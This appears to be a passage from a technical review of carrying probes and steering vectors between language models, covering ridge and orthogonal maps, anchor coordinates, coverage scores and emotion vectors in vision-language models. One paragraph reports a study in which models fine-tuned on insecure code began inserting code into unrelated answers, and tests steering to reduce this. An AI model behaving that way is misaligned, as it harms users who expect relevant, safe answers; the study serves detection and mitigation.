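Converting metres to centimetres works the same way. A displacement of 1 metre becomes 100 centimetres, but a price of 1 dollar per metre becomes 0.01 dollars per centimetre.

Suppose B doubles A's first axis and halves its second, so that $h_B = Mh_A$ with $M = \mathrm{diag}(2,\ 0.5)$, and we want to transfer the direction (1, 1). As a steering vector, it becomes (2, 0.5). The inverse of $M$ is diag(0.5, 2), so as a probe it becomes (0.5, 2). A text with activation (1, −2) in A gets a probe score of 1 − 2 = −1. Its activation in B is (2, −1), and the correctly transferred probe gives the same score, 0.5 × 2 − 2 × 1 = −1. If we had used the steering rule for the probe, the score would have been 2 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, which would put the text on the wrong side of a threshold of zero.

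The opposite mistake is just as bad, because adding (0.5, 2) to B's activation corresponds to adding (0.25, 4) in A, which is mostly along the second axis.

If the map is a rotation $Q$, its reverse is $Q^\top$, and the transpose of that is $Q$, so the two rules give the same vector. The results differ only to the extent that the map also stretches or shrinks some directions.

Sadeghi and Becker credit the rules to Chen and colleagues (2025), who trained the forward and reverse maps together so that each undoes the other. Sadeghi and Becker fit the two maps separately by ridge regression. The forward map has no exact inverse when the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions.

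Equivalently, one can leave the probe in A and translate each of B's activations into A's space before scoring it. Sudakov and colleagues do this because their map is nonlinear and changes with the input, so there is no single vector to transfer. For steering, they translate the activation into the space of the model the steering vector came from, apply the vector there, and translate the resulting change back.

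### Why the best probe is not the best steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker show why it is difficult, even within a single model, to find one direction that works well as both a probe and a steering vector. Such a direction might remove the need to choose a rule.

Let $\Delta\mu$ be the mean difference, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance within each class, which describes how much texts of the same kind differ from one another. If both classes have a normal distribution with the same covariance, the best possible probe is the Fisher discriminant:

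$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Suppose the mean difference is (1, 1), and activations within a class have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The first axis is noisier, so the discriminant, $w = (1/9,\ 1)$, gives it little weight. The discriminant's AUC is 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the mean difference. For steering, however, noise along the first axis is no reason to avoid it. If the model's behaviour depends on how far its activation moves along the mean difference, a push along the discriminant is only 78% as effective as an equally long push along the mean difference.

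Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions running from close to the discriminant to the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A larger $\lambda$ brings the direction closer to the mean difference. All directions were compared at strengths that changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount, so that none would seem better just because it was applied more strongly. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean differences had 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, though, directions near the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference.

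The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. When the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering, that gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. Still, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did.

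The two transfer rules fit this distinction. If $h_B = Mh_A$ exactly and $M$ has an inverse, B's mean difference is $M\Delta\mu$ and its covariance is $M\Sigma M^\top$. Its best probe is then

$$(M\Sigma M^\top)^{-1}M\Delta\mu = (M^{-1})^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

So computing both directions from scratch in model B would give the same results as carrying over model A's mean difference with the steering rule and its best probe with the probe rule.

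### Twelve transfers between three models

Sadeghi and Becker then transferred both kinds of direction between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, on all six ordered pairs of models, for a total of twelve transfers. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive.

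They measured recovery, the share of the native direction's effect that the transferred direction achieves. For probes, they first subtracted the AUC of 0.5 that guessing would give:

$$\text{recovery}_{\text{probe}} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{carried}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{native}} - 0.5}, \qquad \text{recovery}_{\text{steer}} = \frac{\text{effect}_{\text{carried}}}{\text{effect}_{\text{native}}}$$

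For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how much more likely the model was to give the true answer than the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of the model continuing a prompt with a word such as "great" rather than one such as "terrible". The prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was".

| Source → target | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
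|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the native steering effect. Recovery was lower for steering than for probing in every case except when transferring sentiment from Llama to Qwen.

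Before running the tests, the researchers decided to count recovery of at least 80% as strong sharing and below 50% as weak. Two sentiment transfers (Llama to Qwen and Gemma to Qwen) were strong for both probing and steering, and one truthfulness transfer (Llama to Gemma) was strong for probing but weak for steering. The other nine were inconclusive because steering recovery fell between the two thresholds. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the difference between probing and steering as a tendency.

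The evidence that probe recovery tends to exceed steering recovery is somewhat weaker than it looks. When the native probe is nearly perfect, a transferred probe can be noticeably worse and still have a high AUC. On a scale without this ceiling, probe recovery falls to between 65% and 79%, and it exceeds steering recovery in nine of the twelve cases instead of eleven. The twelve cases also involve the same three models, so one unusual model can affect eight of them.

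The maps may account for part of the steering loss. They explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the target's activations on new neutral sentences, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, so a better map might recover more of the steering effect. Still, probes also transferred better than steering for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question. Probes for it kept 89% to 96% of their performance, while steering kept 30% to 79% of its effect on how often the model declined to answer questions it was unsure about.

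The choice of rule matters. When the researchers transferred probes into Gemma by the steering rule, recovery fell to between −10% and 17%. Steering vectors transferred by the probe rule did worse in all twelve cases than those transferred by the steering rule, and the probe-rule vectors from Gemma had almost no effect or a slightly negative one. The difference is most extreme for Gemma because its mean differences hardly work as probes (AUCs of 0.60 and 0.63) but still work as steering vectors.

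An orthogonal map, fitted on the same neutral text, did about as well as ridge regression for probing in ten cases. It did worse when transferring sentiment probes to Gemma, with recoveries of 57% and 76% compared with 86% and 91%. Sadeghi and Becker didn't use it for steering, but Murphy and Brostow did steer with orthogonal maps. They also ran a control worth copying, in which they fitted a second rotation after shuffling the words so that each word in A was paired with the wrong word in B. If a vector still worked after this rotation, its success would not depend on a correct match between the models.

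A transferred vector can recover most of the native vector's effect even when the cosine between them is low, so a low cosine alone doesn't show that a transfer failed. In the two sentiment transfers into Gemma, the cosines were −0.17 and −0.02, but the transferred vectors had 72% and 70% of the native effect. Most of the length of Gemma's own mean difference apparently lies along directions unrelated to sentiment.

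### Anchor coordinates

Researchers can also transfer a direction without fitting a matrix between the models. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) describes each item by its similarity to a fixed set of reference items, called anchors. With 300 anchors, an activation with any number of dimensions becomes a list of 300 cosines. Lists from two models are comparable because each position refers to the same anchor in both.

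Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a space leaves its cosines unchanged, but shifting it can change them, so one should subtract the average activation first. Moschella and colleagues tried the method on about 20,000 English words in two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. The average cosine between a word's vectors in the two sets was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in anchor coordinates.

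Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, use anchors to transfer directions between language models. Their anchors are 300 unlabelled prompts from 15 test sets, among them questions of fact, film reviews and harmful requests. For each model they centre the anchor activations, scale them to length 1 and stack them as the rows of a matrix $\hat A$. A direction $v$ of length 1 in the source then has the anchor coordinates

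$$u = \hat A_{\text{source}}\, v$$

They average $u$ over several source models to get a list $c$, and turn it into a direction in the target:

$$v_{\text{target}} = \hat A_{\text{target}}^\top\, c$$

This adds up the target model's anchor activations, weighting each by how well that anchor matched the direction in the source models. It requires running the target model on only the 300 anchors.

As Kim and Han note, the second step does not exactly undo the first. Carrying a direction $v$ from a model back into the same model gives $\hat A^\top\hat A v$ instead of $v$, which exaggerates the directions along which more of the anchors lie. For example, if two-thirds of the anchors lie along the first axis of a plane and one-third along the second, the direction (1, 1) comes back as a multiple of (2, 1). With one source model, the whole procedure is multiplication by $\hat A_{\text{target}}^\top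 \hat A_{\text{source}}$. This is nearly the matrix used to compute the orthogonal map, but it still includes the stretch $S$, which the orthogonal map leaves out.

Kim and Han compared directions for ten contrasts, such as anger versus joy, in five models. Among Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Phi-4, directions for the same contrast had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 in anchor coordinates. The researchers chose each model's layer to maximise this agreement, which somewhat inflates the average. It would also be easier to interpret alongside the average for mismatched contrasts, such as anger versus joy in one model and refusal in another.

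The steering results are easier to judge because they include native and random directions for comparison. Kim and Han steered Mistral with directions averaged over the other four models. They scored the emotion of its text as a classifier's probability of anger minus its probability of joy. Switching from strong steering towards joy to equally strong steering towards anger raised this score by 1.17 with Mistral's native direction and by 0.53 with the transferred one, while a random direction lowered it by 0.12. For positive against negative sentiment, the changes were 0.50 with the native direction, 0.23 with the transferred one and 0.07 with a random one. The transferred directions therefore recovered about 45% of the native effect in both cases, using only Mistral's activations on the anchors from the target model. Recovery was 71% for refusal on the main test set.

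Gemma 2 was again the exception. The average cosine between its directions and those of the other four models was only 0.19, and for anger against joy it was about 0.25. Gemma may represent these contrasts differently, or its anchor activations may vary mainly along a few directions unrelated to the contrasts, which would also produce low cosines in anchor coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker used ridge maps to transfer probes into a later Gemma with at least 86% recovery, so a low cosine in anchor coordinates is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

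## Why do some transfers fail?

Suppose a researcher transfers a fear direction from model A to model B. As a probe, it performs no better than chance, and as a steering vector, it doesn't make B's stories more fearful. There are four alternative explanations to rule out before concluding that B has no concept of fear.

| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| B lacks the concept | Search for a native direction in B, with several methods and at several layers |
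| The map never saw texts that vary along the concept | Compute how much of the direction the fitting texts cover, or add suitable texts and refit |
| The two layers do not correspond | Try other pairs of layers |
| B's native direction is weak | Measure its effect before transferring anything |
| B's activations contain the concept, but B does not use it | Remove the concept from B's activations and see whether its behaviour changes |

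### Weak native directions

How much of the native direction's gain a transferred direction recovers means little when the native direction hardly works. Armstrong and colleagues tested directions meant to pick the right answer to multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3.2 1B got 37% right unaided and 34% when its own direction was used to choose the answer. They dropped the model as a target on that test because there was no gain for a transferred direction to recover.

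Poor probes may explain part of an apparent loss in transfer. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) compared 17 languages and found that probes transferred less well between languages with more different grammar (a correlation of −0.66), as one would expect if similar languages share representations. However, the languages furthest from the rest also tended to have the worst probes, even when tested in the language they were trained on. In four languages, these native probes did no better than chance.

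A model can represent a concept even when its native direction for that concept is weak. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, Armstrong and colleagues' native sentiment probe classified only 67% of reviews correctly, and probes transferred from other models did better. The model did encode sentiment, but 100 labelled reviews were too few to train a good native probe.

### Layers that do not correspond

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang compared 14 models on 800 reasoning problems. They split each model at the layer where a probe can first predict whether the model will answer correctly. Average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Late layers in different models may therefore have little in common even at the same relative depth, and a transfer that fails there could succeed at an earlier layer.

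The layers that are most similar across two models are not always the best ones to transfer from. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) translated activations from larger models and blended them into smaller ones, using questions that only the larger model had answered correctly. In the pair they describe in most detail, Granite 8B and Phi-3 mini, activations from deeper source layers corrected more answers, up to the deepest layer tested, at 90% of the model's depth.

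### What the map never saw

A map between two models learns only from the variation in the texts used to fit it. In a toy example, model A's activations have two numbers, the first for a text's topic and the second for fear. Model B's activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees, so (x, y) in A corresponds to (−y, x) in B. A ridge map is fitted on four encyclopedia sentences with activations (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0) in A, which differ only in topic. The map explains over 99% of the variation in B's activations on these sentences. But it sends A's fear direction to zero, because the sentences contain no variation in fear and the ridge penalty sets any weights the data don't determine to zero.

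Suppose A's fear direction is (1, 2), which includes a topic component because frightening texts also differ a little in topic. B's native direction is then (−2, 1). With a penalty of 1, the map sends (1, 2) to (0, 0.95), which keeps the topic component and loses the fear component. The result has a cosine of 0.45 with B's native direction, and steering B with it would change a story's topic without adding fear. If the researcher adds two unlabelled texts with activations (0, 3) and (0, −3), the map sends (1, 2) to (−1.89, 0.95), which points almost exactly the same way as B's native direction.

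Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a coverage score. Let the rows of $X$ be A's centred activations on the fitting texts, $\alpha$ the ridge penalty, and $\delta_A$ a mean difference found in A. Then

$$S = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1}X^\top X, \qquad c = \frac{\lVert S\delta_A\rVert}{\lVert \delta_A\rVert}$$

The matrix $S$ applies the ridge penalty's shrinkage, multiplying each component of the direction by $s/(s+\alpha)$, where $s$ is again the squared variation along that component. The score $c$, which can be computed without labels from B, is the share of the direction's length that remains after this shrinkage. It is close to 1 if the texts vary strongly along the whole direction and 0 if they never vary along it. In the toy case, $c$ is 0.43 with the four encyclopedia sentences and 0.95 with all six texts.

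Their Proposition 1 connects the score to transfer. It assumes that B's activations are a linear function of A's plus noise, $h_B = Th_A + b + \varepsilon$, both on the fitting texts and on the texts that define the direction, and that the noise averages zero whatever A's activation is. B's native direction $\delta_B$ is then $T\delta_A$ on average. The carried direction $M\delta_A$ is $TS\delta_A$ on average, so the expected error is

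$$\mathbb{E}[M\delta_A] - \mathbb{E}[\delta_B] = -\alpha\,T(X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1}\delta_A$$

and the angle $\theta$ between the two average directions satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lVert T\rVert\,\lVert\delta_A\rVert}{\lVert T\delta_A\rVert}$$

where $\lVert T\rVert$ is the most that $T$ stretches any vector of length 1. In words, if two models correspond linearly, a carried direction goes wrong on average only because of the part that the fitting texts leave uncovered.

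The proof splits each component of $\delta_A$ into a kept share $s/(s+\alpha)$ and a lost share $\alpha/(s+\alpha)$. The squares of the two shares add up to at most 1, so the lost part is at most $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as long as $\delta_A$. $T$ can stretch the lost part by at most a factor of $\lVert T\rVert$, and dividing by the length of the native direction gives the bound.

If $T$ is a rotation, $\kappa$ is 1. It becomes very large if $T$ nearly flattens the direction, which happens when B hardly responds to a contrast that A represents clearly. The bound is then vacuous, even when coverage is high. So the proposition can't establish that B has the concept, but it helps interpret a failed transfer. The failure is only weak evidence about B if coverage was low, but with high coverage it is evidence for one of the other explanations.

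### Correct answers and film reviews

Armstrong and colleagues tested the account on 11 models (110 ordered pairs) from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They built a correctness direction from 50 labelled questions. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, and then they averaged these differences across questions. To answer a new question, they scored each option with the direction and chose the one with the highest score. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 43% to 82%. For sentiment, they used the mean difference in activations between 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

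Their general map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. To improve its coverage, they added either the answer options of 200 questions from each test, without marking the correct ones, or 256 unlabelled reviews. They used none of these texts to define or test the directions. Recovery here means the share of the native direction's accuracy gain over the unaided model that the transferred direction achieves.

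| Texts used to fit the map | TruthfulQA: coverage | TruthfulQA: recovery | ARC: coverage | ARC: recovery | Sentiment: coverage | Sentiment: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems only | 0.32 | 15% | 0.31 | −66% | 0.30 | 57.5% |
| General questions | 0.64 | 77% | 0.58 | 16% | 0.63 | 81.7% |
| General, plus similar texts from other datasets | 0.73 | 82% | 0.77 | 73% | 0.87 | 88.6% |
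| General, plus unlabelled texts of the tested kind | 0.93 | 98% | 0.83 | 88% | 0.90 | 89.6% |

Native sentiment probes averaged 89.5%, and transferred probes matched them when coverage was high enough. A negative recovery means that choices made with the transferred direction were worse than the model's unaided choices. Random directions recovered none of the gain on either test. Refusal directions followed the same general pattern as those for other concepts.

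On ARC, the general map recovered only 16% of the gain, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, even though its fitting texts included 600 ARC questions. The correctness direction is applied to activations for a question followed by a proposed answer, but the fitting texts contained only questions. Fitting texts on the right topic are therefore not enough if the direction is applied to a different kind of input.

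The coverage score predicts recovery imperfectly. Over thousands of runs, its rank correlation with recovery was 0.68 on TruthfulQA, 0.71 on ARC and 0.45 for sentiment, but these correlations mostly reflect differences between maps. For a given map, the score is a poor predictor of which pairs of models will do well, except on ARC. Similar scores can also correspond to very different recovery on different datasets. Recovery was 77% on TruthfulQA at a coverage of 0.64, but only 43% on ARC at 0.65.

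Adding texts in which the concept varies also makes a success less informative. A map that fits such texts well will send A's mean difference close to B's whenever B's activations respond to the contrast at all, even if the two models place the concept differently relative to everything else. Armstrong and colleagues tested whether the added texts were enough without labels from A. They replaced the transferred direction with the one along which B's activations vary most on the same unlabelled texts. This did worse than the unaided model on ARC and was 22 points less accurate than the native probe for sentiment, though it recovered 86% of the gain on TruthfulQA. For ARC and sentiment, at least, the labels from A contributed to the transfer's success.

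### Which failures coverage explains

In the earlier paper, Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on TruthfulQA questions and tested them on school arithmetic problems, for 20 pairs of models. On new TruthfulQA questions, the maps explained 34% of the variation in the target's activations. On arithmetic, the figure was −383%, far worse than always guessing the average activation. Maps fitted on arithmetic scored −173% on TruthfulQA. Performance collapsed in all 20 pairs, and the researchers concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy separate parts of activation space.

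Limited coverage of domains in the fitting data explains this result without assuming separate spaces. In the later study, by the same three researchers and two others, a map fitted on one of nine domains explained 48% of the variation in that domain but scored −194% on the others. A single linear map fitted on all nine explained 47%. So one map can work for all nine domains if it is fitted on all of them. Variety alone doesn't ensure transfer to a new domain, though, since maps fitted on eight domains still scored −62% on the ninth.

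These negative figures can overstate how badly a map transfers a single direction. A map that misplaces the average activation of a new domain gets a very bad score, but that error cancels when the map is applied to a difference between two averages. The earlier paper also found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how well a map fitted and how many wrong answers the translated activations corrected.

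Gaps in the map's training data might also explain some failures of steering between languages. Chen and colleagues, in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), found that steering vectors transferred better for languages that are common in web text. For Bulgarian, steering Gemma 2 2B succeeded 31% of the time with its own vector and 1% of the time with one transferred from Gemma 2 9B. The map may have been trained on little Bulgarian text, or the larger model's Bulgarian vector may have been poor before the transfer.

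Coverage is at best half of the explanation for the results in Syed (2026), *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Syed trained four small models to write insecure code, and they then put code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a model's own direction for this change reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. Directions transferred from another model also reduced it, by 13 to 46, in six of the twelve ordered pairs of models. But in all six, a random vector of the same length had at least half of the effect, so without this control a failed transfer would have looked like a success.

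Syed fitted the maps on only 115 prompts, far too few to span activation spaces with well over a thousand dimensions. He also worked at each model's last layer, where Armstrong and colleagues found that linear maps fit worse than they do halfway through. Both problems could explain why the carried vectors lost their specific effect, but neither explains why random vectors worked so well. In Qwen, random vectors had little effect when they were as long as the native direction, but a large effect when they were as long as the direction carried from Gemma. The carried vectors were probably so long that adding almost any vector of that length would have disrupted the model.

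### Information that a model may not use

Usama and Chang claim that models share information they hardly use. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether it would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model, where it was right 66% of the time. To test the information's influence, they removed the dimensions that best predicted correctness from a model's activations, and only 1.5% of its answers changed. They ran this second test inside each model, so coverage has no bearing on their claim.

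The evidence for this claim is weak. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe had found very little. Removing the wrong dimensions would also leave the answers unchanged. The 1.5% of answers that changed is measured on only the five problems that all 14 models solved. On the 224 problems that at least ten models solved, 5.5% changed. Still, the distinction between detecting a concept and showing that the model uses it matters for mental states, because a transferred probe could detect fear in a model whose choices never depend on that fear.

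Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to transfer whole activations from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one on questions that require several steps of reasoning. Their map was accurate by the usual measures, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between translated and real activations. Yet adding a little of the translated activation left the larger model's accuracy unchanged at about 9%, and replacing its activations entirely reduced accuracy to below 1%. The translated activations had norms that were far too small, but correcting them barely helped. Inserting the larger model's own activations in the same way did no harm.

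The map fitted closely, so poor coverage is not an obvious cause of the failure. But a cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error nearly a quarter as long as the activation itself, which may be enough to disrupt later layers. The experiment also had little chance of showing a benefit, because both models had read the same question, the sender was the weaker of the two, and even a written message from it did not help. The result shows that a close fit does not guarantee that a translated activation can replace a real one. Steering with a concept direction depends much less on the map's accuracy, because it leaves the rest of the activation in place.

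### Distress in the first person

A map fitted on encyclopedia text can work well enough for some concepts, as it did for Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness and sentiment probes. Pain that a model ascribes to itself would be harder to transfer, because encyclopedias rarely contain a speaker in distress. They are even less likely to contain conversations in which a user insults an AI assistant, like those Tagliabue and colleagues used to test their pain direction.

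Adding encyclopedia articles about pain to the texts used to fit the map might not help, just as 600 ARC questions did not help a direction applied to questions with answers. If a pain direction transferred through such a map had no effect in model B, that would not show that B lacks the concept. The researcher should first compute the coverage score, then refit the map with unlabelled first-person texts and conversations, some distressed and some not, from a different source than the ones that define the direction. She should also transfer a sentiment direction through the same map to check that the map can transfer any direction at all. If coverage was high and B's native pain direction worked, but the transferred one still failed between several pairs of layers, that would be evidence that the two models represent pain differently.

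## Do emotion vectors keep their effect in another model?

Xing and colleagues tested whether models arrange emotion concepts alike and whether a transferred vector still works. They used three vision-language models: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. These models turn images into visual tokens and process them through the same layers as words. A researcher can therefore get one vector for fear from stories and another from photographs of frightened faces, and compare their effects.

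### Building the vectors

The study covers anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, which the psychologist Paul Ekman called basic emotions. Its material comes from seven sources. Three are sets of stories, one each by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL itself. Two are existing collections of face photographs labelled by emotion, AffectNet and RAF-DB. The other two are sets of images from an image generator, one of portraits and one of scenes with an emotional atmosphere. Most sources have 1,200 stories or 3,000 images per emotion, but RAF-DB has at most 500 images.

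The researchers worked at a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model. They averaged the activations over a story's tokens, starting from the 50th, or over an image's visual tokens, and then over all examples of an emotion $e$ to get its class mean $\mu_e$. The emotion vector $v_e$ is

$$d_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{e'}\mu_{e'}, \qquad v_e = \frac{(I-UU^\top)\,d_e}{\lVert (I-UU^\top)\,d_e\rVert}$$

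This is close to the method Sofroniew and colleagues used for Claude, which centres the class means and then removes the directions along which neutral material varies most. The columns of $U$ are those directions, as many as are needed to account for half of the neutral variation. The last step scales the vector to length 1. Three models and seven sources give 21 sets of six vectors.

### Steering how a model reads a face

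To measure a vector's effect, the researchers showed a model a face, asked how the person felt, and began the answer with "They feel". They added the vector at every visual token, scaled to half the average length of an activation. They recorded the change in the log-probability of the matching word, such as "afraid" for fear, and the average change for the other five emotions' words. A selective vector raises the log-probability of the matching word but not the others.

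Qwen3-VL's own AffectNet vectors raised the matched emotion by 4.96 and lowered the others by 1.43 on average. Random vectors of the same length raised both by about 0.2. InternVL3.5's and Ministral-3's own vectors had smaller effects (2.19 and 1.29, respectively).

A rise of 4.96 multiplies a probability by about 140, but that often leaves the model's answer unchanged. The test used faces the model had already labeled correctly, so most of the injected emotions started very unlikely. If "disgusted" starts at one in 10,000, it ends at about one in 70. In a larger test on 3,500 faces, the disgust vector made "disgusted" the model's answer only 32 times. The other five vectors worked on 14% to 60% of the faces tested.

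Other experiments with Qwen3-VL's own vectors suggest that the model uses these directions when it processes faces. Removing the space they span from its activations cut its accuracy on AffectNet faces from 98.6% to 78.1%, while removing a random space of the same size did not lower it. Steering changed the model's answer about emotion on 47% of RAF-DB faces and its answer about gender on 2%. Vectors from stories also worked on faces, and those from Qwen3-VL's own stories raised the matched emotion by 4.77, although their average cosine similarity with the AffectNet vectors was only 0.25.

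The vectors have their largest effect on answers about the person in the picture, but they also affect answers about others. When the test varied whom the question was about, steering raised the matched emotion by 2.37 for the person shown, by 1.61 for the AI assistant and by 1.63 for someone not in the image. The effect for the assistant was no larger than for the absent person, so these results give no reason to think that the vectors represent the model's own state.

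### From Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL

Activations in all three models have 4,096 dimensions, so a vector from one model can be added to another's activations without first being mapped. However, vectors for the same emotion in Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL have cosine similarities near zero, and adding Ministral-3's vectors directly to Qwen3-VL did not selectively raise the matched emotion, which rose by 0.04 while the others rose by 0.18.

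The researchers then fitted an orthogonal map on the two models' activations for 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted by the objects shown. The average cosine rose to 0.47, and the mapped vectors raised the matched emotion by 3.33 and lowered the others by 0.45. With a map fitted on 3,000 neutral AffectNet faces, the cosine was 0.70, and the vectors raised the matched emotion by 4.11 and lowered the others by 0.77. Recovery was therefore 67% with the ImageNet map and 83% with the neutral-face map. Replacing the fitted map with a random rotation gave a rise of only 0.02.

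The table gives the rise in the matched emotion's log-probability for AffectNet vectors in all six directions.

| Source → target | Target's own vectors | No map | ImageNet map | Neutral-face map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 → Qwen3-VL | 4.96 | 0.04 | 3.33 | 4.11 |
| Ministral-3 → InternVL3.5 | 2.19 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-VL → Ministral-3 | 1.29 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| InternVL3.5 → Ministral-3 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
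| InternVL3.5 → Qwen3-VL | 4.96 | 4.83 | 3.89 | 4.46 |
| Qwen3-VL → InternVL3.5 | 2.19 | 2.11 | 1.58 | 1.98 |

Emotion vectors transfer between Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 without a map because the models are related. InternVL3.5 is built on a Qwen3 language model and seems to have kept its coordinates, so the two models' vectors for the same emotion already have a cosine of 0.71, and a map only weakens the steering. The evidence about unrelated models comes from the four transfers to or from Ministral-3, where recovery was 52% to 67% with the ImageNet map and 69% to 89% with the neutral-face map.

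The neutral-face map's advantage depends on where the vectors come from. For vectors from the Qwen3-Max stories, carried from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL, the ImageNet map produced a slightly larger rise (3.01, against 2.83 for the neutral-face map). This is expected under Armstrong and colleagues' coverage account, since portraits probably vary along more of the components of face-derived vectors, and mixed photographs along more of those of story-derived vectors.

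The ImageNet figures may also understate how well the models correspond. After centring, 3,000 images can vary along at most 2,999 of the 4,096 dimensions, which leaves the map undetermined on more than a quarter of them. The average cosine was 0.14 with 100 ImageNet photographs, and it might keep rising with more than 3,000.

### Leaving one emotion out

Xing and colleagues also tried to learn the map from the emotion vectors themselves. In leave-one-emotion-out alignment, they fitted an orthogonal map on five pairs of vectors (Ministral-3's anger with Qwen3-VL's anger, and so on), applied it to the sixth vector, and measured the cosine between the result and that vector's counterpart. They repeated this for each emotion and averaged the six cosines.

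Testing a map on the pairs used to fit it would be uninformative, because in 4,096 dimensions a rotation can roughly line up almost any six vectors with any other six. A map fitted on all six pairs gave cosines of 0.98 or more between Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, but replacing one model's vectors with random ones still gave 0.87. On pairs left out of the fitting, the cosines were between 0.13 and 0.45, depending on the source, and close to zero with random vectors.

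Even the held-out test looks suspect at first, because the six centred vectors sum to zero. Five of them therefore fix the sixth, and any linear map $Q$ preserves the relation:

$$d_{\text{sad}} = -\sum_{e\neq\text{sad}} d_e \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q\,d_{\text{sad}} = -\sum_{e\neq\text{sad}} Q\,d_e$$

A map that carries the other five vectors to the right places must also carry sadness to the right place, even though it was fitted without the sadness vectors. Removing the neutral directions leaves the sum of the six vectors at zero. Scaling each vector to length 1 moves the sum slightly away from zero, but each vector still lies in the space spanned by the other five.

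The study's appendix describes a step that removes most of this help. Before each fit, the researchers centre the five training vectors again, separately in each model, by subtracting their average, which points almost directly away from the sixth vector. The map is then fitted only to differences among the five, such as the difference between fear and anger, so it can place sadness only to the extent that sadness is closer to some of them than to others.

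This probably explains why the held-out cosines are so low between models whose emotion geometries nearly match. If all six emotions were equally far apart, fitting the map on five would give no information about the sixth, and the score would be near zero even if the two models had identical geometries. The Gemini stories, whose vectors are the most evenly spread, do have the lowest score, 0.13.

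A permutation control accounts for any remaining help from the constraint that the vectors sum to zero. The researchers shuffled one model's emotion labels 500 times and refitted all six maps each time. Shuffling doesn't change the vectors' sum, so the constraint can't explain why the correct labels scored 2.6 to 3.7 standard deviations above the average shuffle. The random-vector controls don't test this, because vectors drawn independently don't sum to zero. One of these controls reached 1.92 standard deviations with a cosine of only 0.02, which suggests that the study's threshold of 2 is lenient.

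So the test does detect agreement about the emotions, but only the kind that a table of distances already measures. The fit depends on the angles among each model's emotion vectors and hardly at all on where those vectors lie. When the researchers randomly rotated Ministral-3's vectors before the test, the score barely changed (0.316 against 0.305).

The ImageNet map avoids this problem because it was fitted without any emotion vectors, so the fit couldn't use their sum. It could have failed even if the two models arranged the emotions identically. Its cosines for the six AffectNet emotions ranged from 0.40 to 0.55. These count as at most five successes, because if five of the vectors map well, the sixth must too. The neutral-face map avoids the problem almost as well, although choosing its images required emotion labels to identify the neutral faces.

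### A subspace common to three models

Xing and colleagues rotated the activations of all three models into one frame to find what the models have in common, which pairwise maps don't show. They ran the models on the same images, rotated each model's activations towards a common template, replaced the template with the average of the three rotated sets, and repeated the rotation and averaging. As before, they fitted the rotations on either neutral faces or ImageNet photographs, without using the emotion vectors.

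Next, Xing and colleagues applied the rotations to the emotion vectors and averaged each emotion's vectors over the three models and seven sources to get one consensus vector per emotion. After centring, the six consensus vectors span at most five of the 4,096 dimensions, a space they call the shared emotion subspace.

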